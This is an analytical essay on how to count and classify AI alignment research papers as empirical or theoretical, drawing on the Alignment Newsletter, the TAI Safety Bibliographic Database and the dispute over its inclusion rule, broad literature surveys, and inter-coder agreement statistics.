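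To get back to a weekly schedule, Shah advertised for people who would each write at least 20 summaries, though he was willing to relax that minimum for specialists in subjects the newsletter rarely covered, such as formal verification (proving mathematically that a system behaves as it should). He let contributors choose their own articles. He hoped that more writers would bring a wider range of opinion, because he had developed "idiosyncratic beliefs" and it had become harder for him to see a post as its author did. Six people joined. CHAI announced that contributors could now be paid and that new ones would have to apply formally. The weekly schedule resumed, but by April 2021 more than half of the contributors had stopped writing summaries and Shah was again doing most of the work. The range of subjects in late 2019 and 2020 therefore depended partly on what a changing group of volunteers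 and paid contributors wanted to read.

The end of the run is just as uneven. On the podcast feed, issue 171 is dated January 2022 and issue 172 is dated July 2022. Shah apologised for the gap and said that he had been very busy and was a bit tired of writing the newsletter. Issue 172 consists of job advertisements, prizes and a survey, with no research papers. Issue 173 leads with DeepMind's paper on Gopher, a large language model that the company had announced in December 2021, so sorting papers by newsletter date would put this one in the wrong year.

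### What an entry is evidence of

The archive is good evidence of what one well-placed reader thought other researchers should notice. Shah worked at CHAI and later at DeepMind, read far more than most of his colleagues, and usually wrote without hindsight. If he summarised an experiment in 2018, that experiment existed and somebody in the field considered it relevant to alignment. A few dozen such entries are enough to refute the claim that nobody did empirical work. They are also evidence about whether such work got attention, which is one thing people mean by neglect.

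A missing entry is much weaker evidence. The paper may have been too technical for Shah, too similar to earlier work, or still in the backlog. In 2021 he warned readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's research, and said he often misjudged how important a piece of work was, even by his own standards.

It is less clear how many researchers saw what Shah recommended. The newsletter had 889 subscribers in April 2019 and 2,443 two years later. By May 2022 it had more than 2,600, according to its page on the Effective Altruism Forum. That was far more people than worked in the field. In 2019 Shah thought that safety and policy researchers would account for only 100 to 200 subscribers, even if most of them had signed up. To find out who the rest were, he looked up 25 subscribers at random. Four belonged to the community concerned with existential risk, and two were AI researchers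 sympathetic to it. Six were researchers with no publicly obvious interest in the subject, and he couldn't easily identify another five. The others were students, people who worked with AI start-ups, and people with a general interest.

The share of the newsletter's subscribers who opened a typical issue fell from just over 50% in 2019 to about 39% in 2021, although the number who did roughly doubled, from about 450 to 950. When Shah surveyed readers in 2021, the 66 respondents rated the newsletter 4.47 out of 5 on average, and the benefit they mentioned most often was keeping up with the field. People who worked in the field were more likely than other readers to reply. Only people who read the newsletter would have answered, so the survey could not show how many researchers ignored it.

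Another survey, about alignment resources in general, gives better evidence of how many researchers read the newsletter. Dividing the newsletter's total usefulness score by its average score gives a rough number of users. By this estimate, at most 6 of the 30 respondents who were paid to do technical alignment research engaged with it, as did 16 of the 51 who spent time trying to solve alignment problems. The groups are small and the method is crude, but the figures are hard to reconcile with Shah's belief in 2019 that nearly everyone in the field was reading the newsletter. They also make it risky to assume that researchers had seen an experiment just because he had summarised it.

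## Which papers count as alignment research?

Dan Hendrycks began summarising papers on adversarial examples for the newsletter, but many of the machine learning researchers who studied the subject had no particular interest in transformative AI. Some wanted image classifiers that an attacker couldn't fool, and others wanted classifiers that kept working in fog or poor light. Anyone counting alignment papers has to decide whether to include theirs. Most of these papers report experiments on trained models, so the decision can determine what share of the counted papers is empirical.

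Suppose that in one year people worried about TAI publish 60 papers, 20 of them experimental. Other researchers publish 140 experimental papers on robustness, which is a model's ability to keep working when its inputs are unusual or someone has tampered with them. Ten of these 140 papers have a co-author at a company with a safety team.

| Inclusion rule | Papers in corpus | Experimental papers | Experimental share |
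|---|---|---|---|
| Papers written out of concern about TAI | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| The same, plus robustness papers from companies with safety teams | 70 | 30 | 43% |
| All papers on safety topics | 200 | 160 | 80% |

The experimental share rises from a third to four-fifths without anyone misclassifying a paper.

### The bibliographic database

Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released the first public version of their *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* in December 2020. Riedel, who described himself as a layman in the field, volunteered his time and paid Deibel $20 an hour with his own money. They asked safety organisations what their staff had written, emailed some individual researchers, searched Google Scholar, and went through existing reviews and bibliographies.

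Riedel and Deibel sorted items by four yes-or-no properties: whether the item was in a formal format, came from a safety organisation, was about technical rather than meta safety, and dated from 2016 or later. Of the 16 possible combinations, they aimed for near-complete coverage of only two, formal technical work and formal meta work from safety organisations since 2016. These two contain about 360 items. The other combinations contain about 570 more, but coverage there is patchy.

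Formal formats include preprints, white papers, books and theses as well as reviewed articles. Riedel and Deibel accepted blog posts only if they had become well known in the field. They counted 17 bodies as safety organisations, including small ones such as MIRI and the research group Ought, and larger ones such as DeepMind and OpenAI. They generally assigned a paper to an organisation if an author listed that organisation as an affiliation or acknowledged its funding, so one co-author at DeepMind could bring a paper into the part of the database with the fullest coverage.

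The technical category includes some philosophy. A paper on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted your choice, counts as technical because it is relevant to how to design an AI system. Philosophy about how people should deploy AI counts as meta safety.

Riedel and Deibel also kept many of the papers they rejected, tagged "NotSafety", and tagged borderline cases "AmbiguousSafety". They said they had more than 1,500 papers to classify, which suggests that they rejected over 500. Someone with a different inclusion rule could recheck the rejected papers. But these are mostly papers that earlier reviewers had thought worth listing, so they are not a fair sample of everything the rule excludes.

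### The test of motive

To qualify for the database, a paper must be directly motivated by the challenge of ensuring that TAI turns out well, and must contribute something substantial to meeting it. Riedel and Deibel exclude a paper if it "would likely have been written even in the absence of TAI-safety concerns". A paper must also have substantial content on safety, not only on making AI more capable, and be written for researchers. The quality bar is very low, and anything a preprint server would accept passes.

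A paper can count without mentioning TAI, because Riedel and Deibel wanted to include researchers who avoided the subject for the sake of appearances. They therefore sometimes had to judge unstated motives, which they admitted was subjective. They thought they had no choice, because counting every paper relevant to safety would have included far too many. Papers on adversarial examples, for instance, are relevant to safety, but they believed researchers studied the topic to improve performance and near-term safety.

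Papers on robustness and verification generally fail the test, because thousands of engineers have ordinary reasons to want a robust image classifier. Papers on the foundations of decision theory for advanced AI generally pass, because few people outside the safety community would have written them. If safety researchers persuade the rest of the machine learning field to take up a problem, later papers on it are less likely to qualify, because someone would have written them anyway.

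### Steinhardt's objection

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher and co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, questioned the selection in the comments on Riedel and Deibel's announcement. The database included a paper called AugMix but not one usually known as *Common Corruptions*. AugMix trains an image classifier on blends of distorted pictures to make it more accurate on distorted images. *Common Corruptions* tests how well classifiers handle blur, noise, bad weather and other distortions. Steinhardt pointed out that the two papers had the same first author, Hendrycks, and the same publication year, but *Common Corruptions* had four times as many citations. It would have topped the database's 2019 list by a wide margin. He said the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind.

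He found a similar gap in research on verification, which here means proving that no small change to an input can alter a model's answer. The database included a paper on this by Aditi Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Percy Liang, but not Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's method, which calculates a region that must contain every output a network could give for slightly altered versions of an input, then checks that the whole region leads to the same answer. It also left out work by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, who add random noise to many copies of an input and take the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, they can prove that small changes to the input won't alter it.

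Steinhardt thought the omissions probably affected junior doctoral students most. He said Raghunathan and Hendrycks would be at or near the top of the citation list in most years if the database had all their relevant work. He admitted he was biased about those two, but in the case of Wong and Cohen he was asking for other people's papers to be included alongside his own.

Riedel replied that the database was tilted towards safety organisations rather than large ones. If anything, it favoured small ones, because they tended to answer his emails. He had no easy way to track researchers outside these organisations, and agreed that this was unfair. But he now thought Hendrycks's papers were very borderline and that he would probably leave them out if he classified them again, since people would have written them even if nobody had been working on TAI safety. He added the papers Steinhardt had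 named, but guessed that he would drop them at the next year's review.

Steinhardt replied that if the papers by Wong and Cohen were excluded, about half of DeepMind's papers should be too, because they covered almost identical topics and some were follow-ups to Wong's. Riedel said he would also exclude most of those DeepMind papers.

Steinhardt also believed that most of the CHAI and DeepMind papers in the database would fail the test of motive. He accepted that someone else would probably have produced papers like the ones he was defending within three years, but thought it unreasonable to require work that nobody else would have done. He added that judging by motive could lead compilers to rely on an organisation's brand. Riedel agreed that it could, but explained that he was asking whether a topic was unusually likely to lead to results on TAI safety, not about the researchers' personal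 motives.

The test Riedel described in the comments differs slightly from the rule he and Deibel published. Verification may well be unusually likely to help with TAI safety and still be a topic that plenty of people would study anyway. If so, it passes Riedel's test but fails the published rule.

Steinhardt then imagined that a small group at MIRI had worked on verification and that academics had taken little notice. He thought the group's papers would reliably have been included in the database. In reality academics had taken up verification, which he credited to two early papers, one by Wong and Kolter and one by Raghunathan, Liang and himself. He considered this outcome strictly better than the imagined one, so he could not see why only the MIRI papers should count. Either they should not be the only ones to count, or there were two kinds of verification and only one was relevant, or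 inclusion in the database depended on something other than impact.

Riedel chose to exclude MIRI's hypothetical papers. He conceded that he might have included them had they been real, because MIRI would have explained their connection to TAI in the text. That explanation would have either helped him see the connection or misled him, as a non-expert, into seeing a stronger one than there was. He expected actual inconsistencies mainly among papers from CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind, which did a lot of other research alongside their safety work. Whenever he found one, he would lean heavily towards excluding all the papers involved.

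Steinhardt suggested making an exception for early papers that had started a productive line of research, such as those on adversarial examples by Christian Szegedy and Ian Goodfellow. Riedel thought an ideal database would include them, but he could not identify such papers himself. Even after looking at the abstracts of the papers by Wong and Raghunathan, he could not tell that they were notable. A high citation count would not be enough either, since he would need to know how many of the citations came from papers on TAI safety. He and Deibel had tried following citations and looking through researchers' web pages, but had found too few new papers for the time it took.

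Steinhardt showed that the database did not follow its own rule consistently and partly used affiliation instead. Riedel nearly conceded this when he agreed to drop DeepMind's papers. Whether most of the papers from CHAI and DeepMind would fail the test is less certain, because Steinhardt did not check each one. Riedel's main defence, a strong one, was that two people working on a side project could not assess every paper on robustness. When he asked for a better rule that they could apply in the time they had, Steinhardt said he didn't yet know how to write one.

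Adding papers like Wong's and Cohen's would raise the share of empirical papers, while removing DeepMind's similar papers instead would lower it. The count also depends on which copy of the database is used. The downloadable snapshot dates from the day of the announcement, so it should lack the papers Riedel added after the exchange.

The choice between the rules depends on what people mean when they say that safety research neglected experiments. They may mean that people worried about TAI spent too much of their time on theory. A test of motive is then appropriate, because a robustness paper by someone who never thought about TAI is no evidence of how the worried people spent their time. They may instead mean that the world lacked experimental results that would help make AI safe. In that case motive is irrelevant, and Cohen's paper counts. Two people could therefore agree about every paper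 and still disagree about whether experiments were neglected. The database as it stood in 2020 is an imperfect guide to either claim, since it leaves out most outside work on robustness but includes a good deal of DeepMind's.

### What broad searches find

Surveys that select papers by topic usually find far more of them. Juric and colleagues wrote a separate search query for each area of AI safety. For adversarial robustness, the query was "adversarial examples". For value alignment, a paper had to contain "value alignment" or "alignment problem", as well as the words "artificial" and "ethics". These queries favour robustness, because any indexed paper that mentioned adversarial examples would match, while a technical paper on learning from human preferences could easily fail to match the value alignment query.

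Juric and colleagues adjusted their queries until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant. This limits the number of irrelevant papers but doesn't show how many relevant ones were missed. A query could return 100 papers, 90 of them relevant, and miss a thousand other relevant papers. Juric and colleagues did not search for verification as a separate area because they could not find a query with sufficiently relevant results, though Wong and Kolter's paper could still turn up under "adversarial examples".

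In Juric and colleagues' results for technical safety, two journals, *Expert Systems with Applications* and *IEEE Access*, together account for 486 articles. That is more than the 360 or so database items for which Riedel and Deibel attempted full coverage, although Juric and colleagues went back to 1985.

For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two academic indexes in November 2023 for papers that had a term for AI or machine learning in the title, abstract or keywords, together with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The papers also needed a word connected with designing, deploying, operating or retiring a system. After removing duplicates, they had 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They read titles and abstracts, then full texts, and kept 383.

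Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also used motive as a test, excluding any paper whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms. Concern about any kind of safety was enough, whereas Riedel and Deibel asked about transformative AI in particular and did not require the paper to state a motive. Riedel was inclined to leave out *Common Corruptions*, while Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list it among the field's representative and influential contributions, along with papers on adversarial examples by Goodfellow and colleagues and by Aleksander Madry and colleagues.

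Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that their results challenge the common view that AI safety is mainly about existential risk, but their choice of search terms and sources partly led to that conclusion. The search term "robust" is common in statistics and engineering, and the largest group of papers they found deals with noise and outliers in data. They also excluded internet forums and any preprints they didn't reach through citations. They acknowledge both exclusions, which probably removed much of the research motivated by TAI.

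The largest count, about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, appears in *The state of global AI safety research* from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University. Staff at the university's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) labelled research articles as focused on AI safety or not, and ETO trained a classifier on those labels, according to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*. Prominent themes include fairness, explainable machine learning, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and detecting inputs unlike those a model was trained on. The worldwide total would be higher, because ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract.

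| Compiler | Years covered | Papers | Ordinary robustness research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riedel and Deibel, main part | 2016–2020 | About 360 | Excluded by the rule, though some from safety organisations got in |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Up to November 2023 | 383 | Included if the paper gives safety as a motive |
| Juric and colleagues | 1985–2019 | More than 3,000 | Included if the paper mentions "adversarial examples" |
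| ETO | 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | Included |

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), a CSET report, covers robustness alongside interpretability and reward learning. CSET is one of Riedel and Deibel's 17 safety organisations, so outsiders are not the only ones who use the broad definition, which includes robustness.

The broad surveys all show that the field was growing. Juric and colleagues found a significant increase from 2015, with hardly any work on AI policy before 2018. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found increasing growth from 2016. According to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024), ETO's yearly figure rose from around 1,800 to over 7,000 between 2017 and 2022. The 2017 figure alone is five times the number of papers in the main part of Riedel and Deibel's database, which covers five years. This growth doesn't show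 that the empirical share rose, since a broad corpus could have been mostly experimental from the beginning.

A count can also be small because the compilers look in only a few places, even if they apply no test of motive. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, and reports that the number on safety rose more than a hundredfold between 2019, when it was nine, and 2026. A looser definition that let in nine more papers for 2019 alone would cut that growth by half.

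*Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) avoids a single yes-or-no decision by keeping work from adjacent areas separate. It collects alignment papers, books, interviews and other material, and uses 1,679 research articles from adjacent areas as a baseline for comparison. Someone counting experiments could report the empirical share with and without the adjacent papers, so that readers could see how much the result depends on the inclusion rule. Someone would still have to decide which papers are adjacent.

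### Would other people draw the line in the same place?

Riedel and Deibel's labels have had one large outside test. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) tested language models on 11 sorting tasks of the kind that people give to research assistants. In one task, the models had to decide whether items from the database's files were TAI safety research. They received 50 labelled examples and instructions based on the inclusion rule, and were scored on another 1,639 items. Paid crowd workers labelled a random 100 of those items. They saw the full rule and the examples, and could search the internet. Five workers labelled each item, and the most common answer counted.

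The score, called F1, combines what share of the items given a label were labeled correctly and what share of the items that should have that label received it. Alex and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for the two labels. A perfect score is 1.

| Labeller | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, with examples | 0.656 |
| GPT-2, with examples | 0.612 |
| Crowd workers | 0.609 |
| AdaBoost, a simpler program that counts words and phrases | 0.556 |
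| GPT-3, without examples | 0.362 |
| Same label for every item | 0.344 |

We can work out from the bottom row how evenly the items were divided. If a share *p* of them has the more common label, giving every item that label scores *p* ÷ (1 + *p*), so a score of 0.344 means *p* is about 52%. With a split this even, tossing a coin would score about 0.50, so the crowd workers were only moderately better than chance at reproducing Riedel and Deibel's decisions. Their average score over all 11 tasks was 0.735.

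Alex and colleagues plausibly attribute the low score to the workers' lack of expertise in AI safety. GPT-3's small lead over the workers could easily be luck, because the workers labelled only 100 items. GPT-3's poor result without examples doesn't show that the written rule was unclear, since it did badly without examples on most of the tasks. The most important missing figure is a score for safety researchers, because if they had also disagreed with the labels, the boundary between alignment research and other work would be in doubt.

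These results are for 2021 models. In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022), a new training method beat the crowd workers' average across the 11 tasks, 75.8% to 73.5%. A good enough model could probably learn to imitate Riedel and Deibel closely and sort thousands of papers as they would, but it would also copy their mistakes. Riedel wrote in the task's documentation that they had used "subjective criteria we invented" and had undoubtedly made errors in applying them.

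A few of the errors among the 50 examples are easy to find. One item labelled as TAI safety research, a 2005 paper by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, is about the risk that physical disasters, such as a microscopic black hole, will destroy the Earth, rather than about AI. Other decisions are harder to assess. A paper by Daniel Brown and colleagues on inferring what people want from which demonstrations they prefer has the safety label, possibly because its title begins with the word "Safe". A paper by Andreea Bobu and colleagues does not have the label, although it is about a robot that asks a person to teach it about things that matter to them and that it has failed to consider.

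The opening article of the Circuits series, in which Cammarata and colleagues set out to reverse-engineer a neural network, was also labelled "not TAI safety research". Larks counted *Curve Circuits*, a later article in the same series, among the excellent papers of 2021.

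## How can a paper be classed as empirical machine learning work?

Someone who has decided which papers belong to the field still has to find out what method produced each paper's result. Larks's tags do not show this, as the three FHI and CHAI papers he tagged #IRL (inverse reinforcement learning) in 2021 illustrate.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor treats whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least *c*. This threshold depends on how bad the doctor thinks it is to treat someone unnecessarily, compared with missing a heart attack. An observer who knows the probabilities can narrow down *c* by watching which patients the doctor treats. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the observer will be within ε of the right answer, with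 probability at least 1 − δ, after seeing this many decisions:

*m* ≥ log(2/δ) ÷ (*p*ε)

Here *p* measures how densely the cases cluster around the threshold. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *p* is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate *c* to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If every diagnosis is certain, no number of decisions is enough. The argument consists of theorems, and Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that they did not analyse algorithms for the inference.

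*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) also mainly proves theorems. Its imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the teacher, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. If three models put the probability of an action at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the imitator uses 0.1. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the teacher what to do. The 2022 journal version includes a small simulation.

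The third #IRL paper, by Lindner and colleagues, is mainly experimental, so it counts as empirical. At least one of the other two does not, so the three papers can't be classed as a group.

### A coding scheme

A coder therefore needs a separate column for method. People disagree about how much of a paper has to be experimental, so two rules are useful. Under the strict rule, a paper counts as empirical only if its main result comes from an experiment on a trained model. The lenient rule also counts papers with supporting experiments, benchmarks or competitions, and analyses of published model results.

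To apply the strict rule, the coder can write down the abstract's main claim and ask whether it would still have support if the authors had never trained, tested or inspected a model. If not, the paper is strictly empirical.

| What the authors did | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, tested or inspected a learned model to get their main result | Yes | Yes |
| Built a benchmark and reported, as a main finding, how trained models did on it | Yes | Yes |
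| Announced a benchmark or competition without such a finding | No | Yes |
| Proved theorems and tested a learned model in support | No | Yes |
| Analysed results that other people had published about models | No | Yes |
| Proved theorems about a learning algorithm, with at most a toy illustration | No | No |
| Plotted equations, surveyed a field, or proposed an experiment | No | No |

Gridworlds are small, simple simulated environments in which a program moves from square to square. If the program learned its behaviour from data or by trial and error, the experiment counts in the same way as one on a large neural network. This classification doesn't depend on how useful the experiment was. The coder can record the type of system in another column, so that readers who think gridworlds tell us little about advanced AI can leave them out. If the authors wrote down all the rules of the environment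 and calculated the best moves exactly, nothing was learned and the paper counts under neither rule.

Theory about learning algorithms is harder to classify, because papers such as Laidlaw and Russell's are full of machine learning vocabulary. But a theorem about how many examples a learner needs is not an empirical result. Graphs can also make a theoretical paper look empirical. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), for example, plots the results for an imaginary content recommender. The recommender's designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they set it to maximise only the first two. In the plot, total value rises, levels off and then drops. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derived these curves from equations they chose, without training a recommender.

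Blog posts that report experiments should count on the same terms as papers, though the coder can record the format separately. Proposals for experiments, such as those by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger in issue 162 of the newsletter, do not count under either rule until somebody carries them out. Experiments on people alone do not count either, because they involve no learned model.

It also helps to copy out the sentence each code is based on and note which version of the paper it came from. Authors sometimes add experiments between the preprint and the journal version, so two careful coders can disagree because they read different versions.

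### Eighteen entries from 2021

The table below codes the seven FHI entries with commentary in Larks's 2021 review, followed by the first eleven of the twelve under CHAI. One of these entries, *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), studies games in which players do best together by cooperating but can lose out if the other side does not.

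| Entry | Larks's tag | Strict | Lenient | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, imitation | #IRL | No | No | Theorems with a toy example |
| Evans and colleagues, truthful AI | #Strategy | No | No | Discussion of standards and governance |
| Lin and colleagues, TruthfulQA | #Other | Yes | Yes | Tests of language models |
| Ord and colleagues, UK resilience | #Policy | No | No | Policy recommendations |
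| Manheim and Sandberg, limits of value | #Other | No | No | Philosophy and physics |
| Hammond and colleagues, influence diagrams | #GameTheory | No | No | Mathematical way of representing games |
| Finnveden, extrapolating GPT | #Forecasting | No | Yes | Analysis of published model results |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, unsolved problems | #Overview | No | No | Research agenda |
| Laidlaw and Russell, uncertain decisions | #IRL | No | No | Theorems |
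| Roman and colleagues, cooperation | #GameTheory | No | Yes | Theorems with tests of trained policies |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, Jiminy Cricket | #ValueLearning | Yes | Yes | Moral labels used to steer agents in text games |
| Filan and colleagues, clusterability | #Interpretability | Yes | Yes | Trained networks compared with random ones |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, misaligned AI | #AgentFoundations | No | No | Theorems with plotted equations |
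| Critch, multipolar failure | #Scenarios | No | No | Scenarios and argument |
| Shah and colleagues, BASALT | #ValueLearning | No | Yes | Competition in the game Minecraft |
| Hod and colleagues, modularity | #Interpretability | Yes | Yes | Inspection of groups of neurons |
| Lindner and colleagues, simulating the past | #IRL | Yes | Yes | Simulated robots |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | #ValueLearning | Yes | Yes | Agents trained on human feedback |

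Six of the 18 entries (33%) are empirical under the strict rule, and nine (50%) are empirical under the lenient rule. Of the five tags Larks used more than once, only #Interpretability has entries that all have the same codes.

Larks's summaries are a better guide than his tags, but they can also mislead. He wrote that Laidlaw and Russell present an approach for learning what people value, which sounds as if they might have tested it. He described Roman and colleagues' work as a game theory paper that proves results about a trade-off, but they also propose a method for training policies and evaluate it on repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. Someone relying on the summaries could easily make two mistakes, including Laidlaw and Russell in the lenient count and leaving out Roman and colleagues. The total would still be nine.

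The codes above for Cohen, Laidlaw, Roman and Zhuang come from the papers themselves. The other fourteen codes are based mainly on Larks's summaries, which usually make it fairly clear whether anyone trained or tested a model. Reading those fourteen papers in full might still change a code or two, most likely by revealing a small experiment that Larks didn't mention.

The closest decision is whether to count Cohen and colleagues' simulation. In it, the imitator learns to recommend restaurants to a travel agency's fussy clients, starting with about half a million possible models of the agent it is copying. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help on an average of about 487 of 32,768 steps, and no client ever quit. Because the simulation actually runs a learning algorithm, a coder could reasonably call it a supporting experiment, which would raise the lenient count to ten (56%). The table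 leaves it out, but only because of a fine distinction in stated purpose. Cohen and colleagues present it as a toy example to illustrate how the imitator works, whereas Roman and colleagues say they are testing their method.

How benchmark papers are classed affects the strict count more. TruthfulQA and Jiminy Cricket each provide a benchmark and report the results of testing models on it. On TruthfulQA, the more advanced models repeated more misconceptions. A coder who classed both papers just as benchmarks would count only four strictly empirical entries (22%).

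The shares also depend on the denominator. The entries by Evans, Ord, and Manheim and Sandberg are about policy, strategy and philosophy, so they wouldn't be expected to contain experiments on models. Without them, the shares rise to 40% (6 of 15) under the strict rule and 60% (9 of 15) under the lenient one. Critch's scenarios contain no experiments either, but they stay in because they are about how AI systems could go wrong together. People who say that researchers neglected experiments usually mean technical research, so 15 is probably the better denominator for testing their claim. Using it requires the coder to decide which papers are technical before looking at their methods, since otherwise theoretical papers could be excluded for lacking experiments.

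These 18 entries come from two organisations in a single year, and Larks picked the CHAI papers that interested him most, so they are not a random sample. Only one of the seven FHI entries is strictly empirical, compared with five of the eleven from CHAI, so the overall share depends heavily on how many entries come from each. Adding MIRI's four entries for 2021, none of which has an experiment on a trained model as its main result, would lower the strict share to 27%. Adding OpenAI's three instead would raise it to 38%, if the paper on Codex counts as safety research. Even if the 18 were a random sample, the usual 95% interval for small samples would put the true share between about 16% and 56%.

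### Agreement between coders

When two people code the same papers, the simplest measure of agreement is the fraction on which they give the same answer. This can look high by luck. If two coders each call 90% of papers theoretical and choose which ones at random, they will still agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, named after the statistician Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

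Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder says yes. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

We can try this out by treating the strict and lenient rules as two coders. They agree on 15 of the 18 entries, so *p*ₒ is 0.83. The strict rule gives a yes for a third of the entries and the lenient rule for half. By chance, both would give a yes for 1/3 × 1/2 of the entries and a no for 2/3 × 1/2, so *p*ₑ is 0.5. That makes κ = (0.83 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or about 0.67.

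This figure measures how far apart the rules are on these entries. It doesn't show whether two people would apply either rule in the same way. Every paper that passes the strict rule also passes the lenient one, so the two "coders" can disagree in only one direction. If *s* is the strict share and *l* is the lenient share, the formula reduces to:

κ = 2*s*(1 − *l*) ÷ (*s* + *l* − 2*sl*)

Anyone who knows the two shares can therefore calculate κ without looking at the papers. κ falls sharply when a few close decisions are reversed.

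| Decision | Strict | Lenient | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table of entries | 6 | 9 | 0.67 |
| Count Cohen's toy example as a supporting experiment | 6 | 10 | 0.57 |
| Treat TruthfulQA and Jiminy Cricket only as benchmarks | 4 | 9 | 0.44 |
| Make both changes | 4 | 10 | 0.37 |

A proper test needs two people who apply the same rule without seeing each other's answers. They should compare individual papers as well as totals, because the mistakes about Laidlaw and Roman cancel out in the total. A coder who made both mistakes and one who made neither would each report nine lenient papers, but they would agree on only 16 of the 18 papers (κ = 0.78). Even high agreement would not prove the codes right, since two people who relied on the same misleading summaries would probably make the same mistakes.

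### How recent studies code safety papers

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) describes a more formal procedure, which he registered in advance. He plans to draw a random sample of at least 30 papers from four areas: learning from human feedback, safety evaluation (including red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave), interpretability and robustness. Two people will code each paper by answering five yes-or-no questions about how researchers report their work, such as whether anyone has independently checked the main claim. They will also report how well their answers agree. None of the questions is about whether a paper is empirical or theoretical, so he will not measure what share of the papers is empirical.

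So far he has reported a pilot of ten papers, which he coded alone. Nine had a substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risks, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. He warns that nobody can assess the reliability of the codes until a second person has coded the papers. Four of the ten reported worst-case or adversarial tests. These were all the papers on safety evaluation and robustness, and none from the other two areas. If the pilot had included equal numbers from each area, the same pattern would have put the share reporting such tests at 50% instead of 40%. A count of empirical papers can shift in the same way when the mix of organisations changes.

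Navaie also reports a κ of 0.79 from a separate audit of eight alignment papers. The audit used different papers and a different scoring sheet, so it shows that coders can apply that sheet fairly consistently, but not that the pilot's coding was reliable. Under the sheet's useful rule for close cases, a paper gets the lower score unless it clearly meets the standard for the higher one. A coder who adopted this rule here would put doubtful papers in the lenient count only. The strict count might then be somewhat low, but probably by a similar amount each year.

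In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They drew up 11 research approaches after reading existing agendas and consulting experts, then assigned each paper to the approach that fitted best. Improving human feedback had the most papers, with 31, and two approaches had none. The approaches are topics, so a theorem about human feedback and an experiment on it would go in the same group.

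Delaney and colleagues categorised the papers from their titles and abstracts. These would probably be enough to assign most strict codes, since abstracts usually state the main result. Relying on them is riskier for the lenient count. Roman and colleagues mention their tests in the abstract, but Cohen and colleagues do not mention their simulation.

Delaney and colleagues had a language model review their categories and changed some of them after the review. Their methods section gives no figure for agreement, either between people or between people and the model. They put the list of papers and their categories online, so anyone can reclassify them. They also had to reissue the study because an error in their code had left out relevant papers. Having a second person classify the papers would not have revealed the omission, because that person would have worked from the same incomplete list.

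A former financial trader who was new to AI safety compiled a 2026 database by having Claude, Anthropic's language model, do nearly all the reading. He started with about 350 papers from existing lists and from Claude's searches, then collected about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them. Claude read, summarised and tagged the roughly 3,000 that it had confidently classified as safety papers. The database has since grown to nearly 4,000 papers.

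He doesn't report comparing Claude's tags with a person's. Claude also scored the papers for novelty, applicability and computing requirements, and he advises readers not to rely much on those scores. He used two versions of Claude, switching to the cheaper one when he saw how many papers there would be, so some differences between papers could come from the change of model. The database starts in 2020, so it could not provide a count for most of the period in dispute, and he expects it to be missing papers from 2020 and 2021 in particular.

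His approach could still make a larger count practical. A language model could apply the strict and lenient rules to every paper in the older records and quote the sentence that supports each classification. A person could check that quote much faster than they could read the paper. It is probably also easier to judge whether anyone trained a model than whether concern about transformative AI motivated the work, which language models judged poorly in 2021.

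The model's errors would matter most if they were more common in one direction. Suppose that 40% of papers are empirical, and that a model recognises 95% of those but also labels 10% of the others as empirical. It will report a share of 44% (0.95 × 40% plus 0.10 × 60%). People can measure both error rates by coding a random sample themselves, and then correct the result:

true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

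In this case, (0.44 − 0.10) ÷ (0.95 − 0.10) gives back 40%. The sample should include enough papers from each year to measure that year's error rates separately, because a model that is worse at recognising older experiments could create a false trend. A second language model could repeat the work more cheaply, but it might make the same mistakes.

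## What do the records show for each year from 2014 to 2021?

None of the main records properly covers 2014 or 2015. Evidence for those years has to come from research agendas, grants and organisations' own publication lists, and is much weaker than the evidence for later years.

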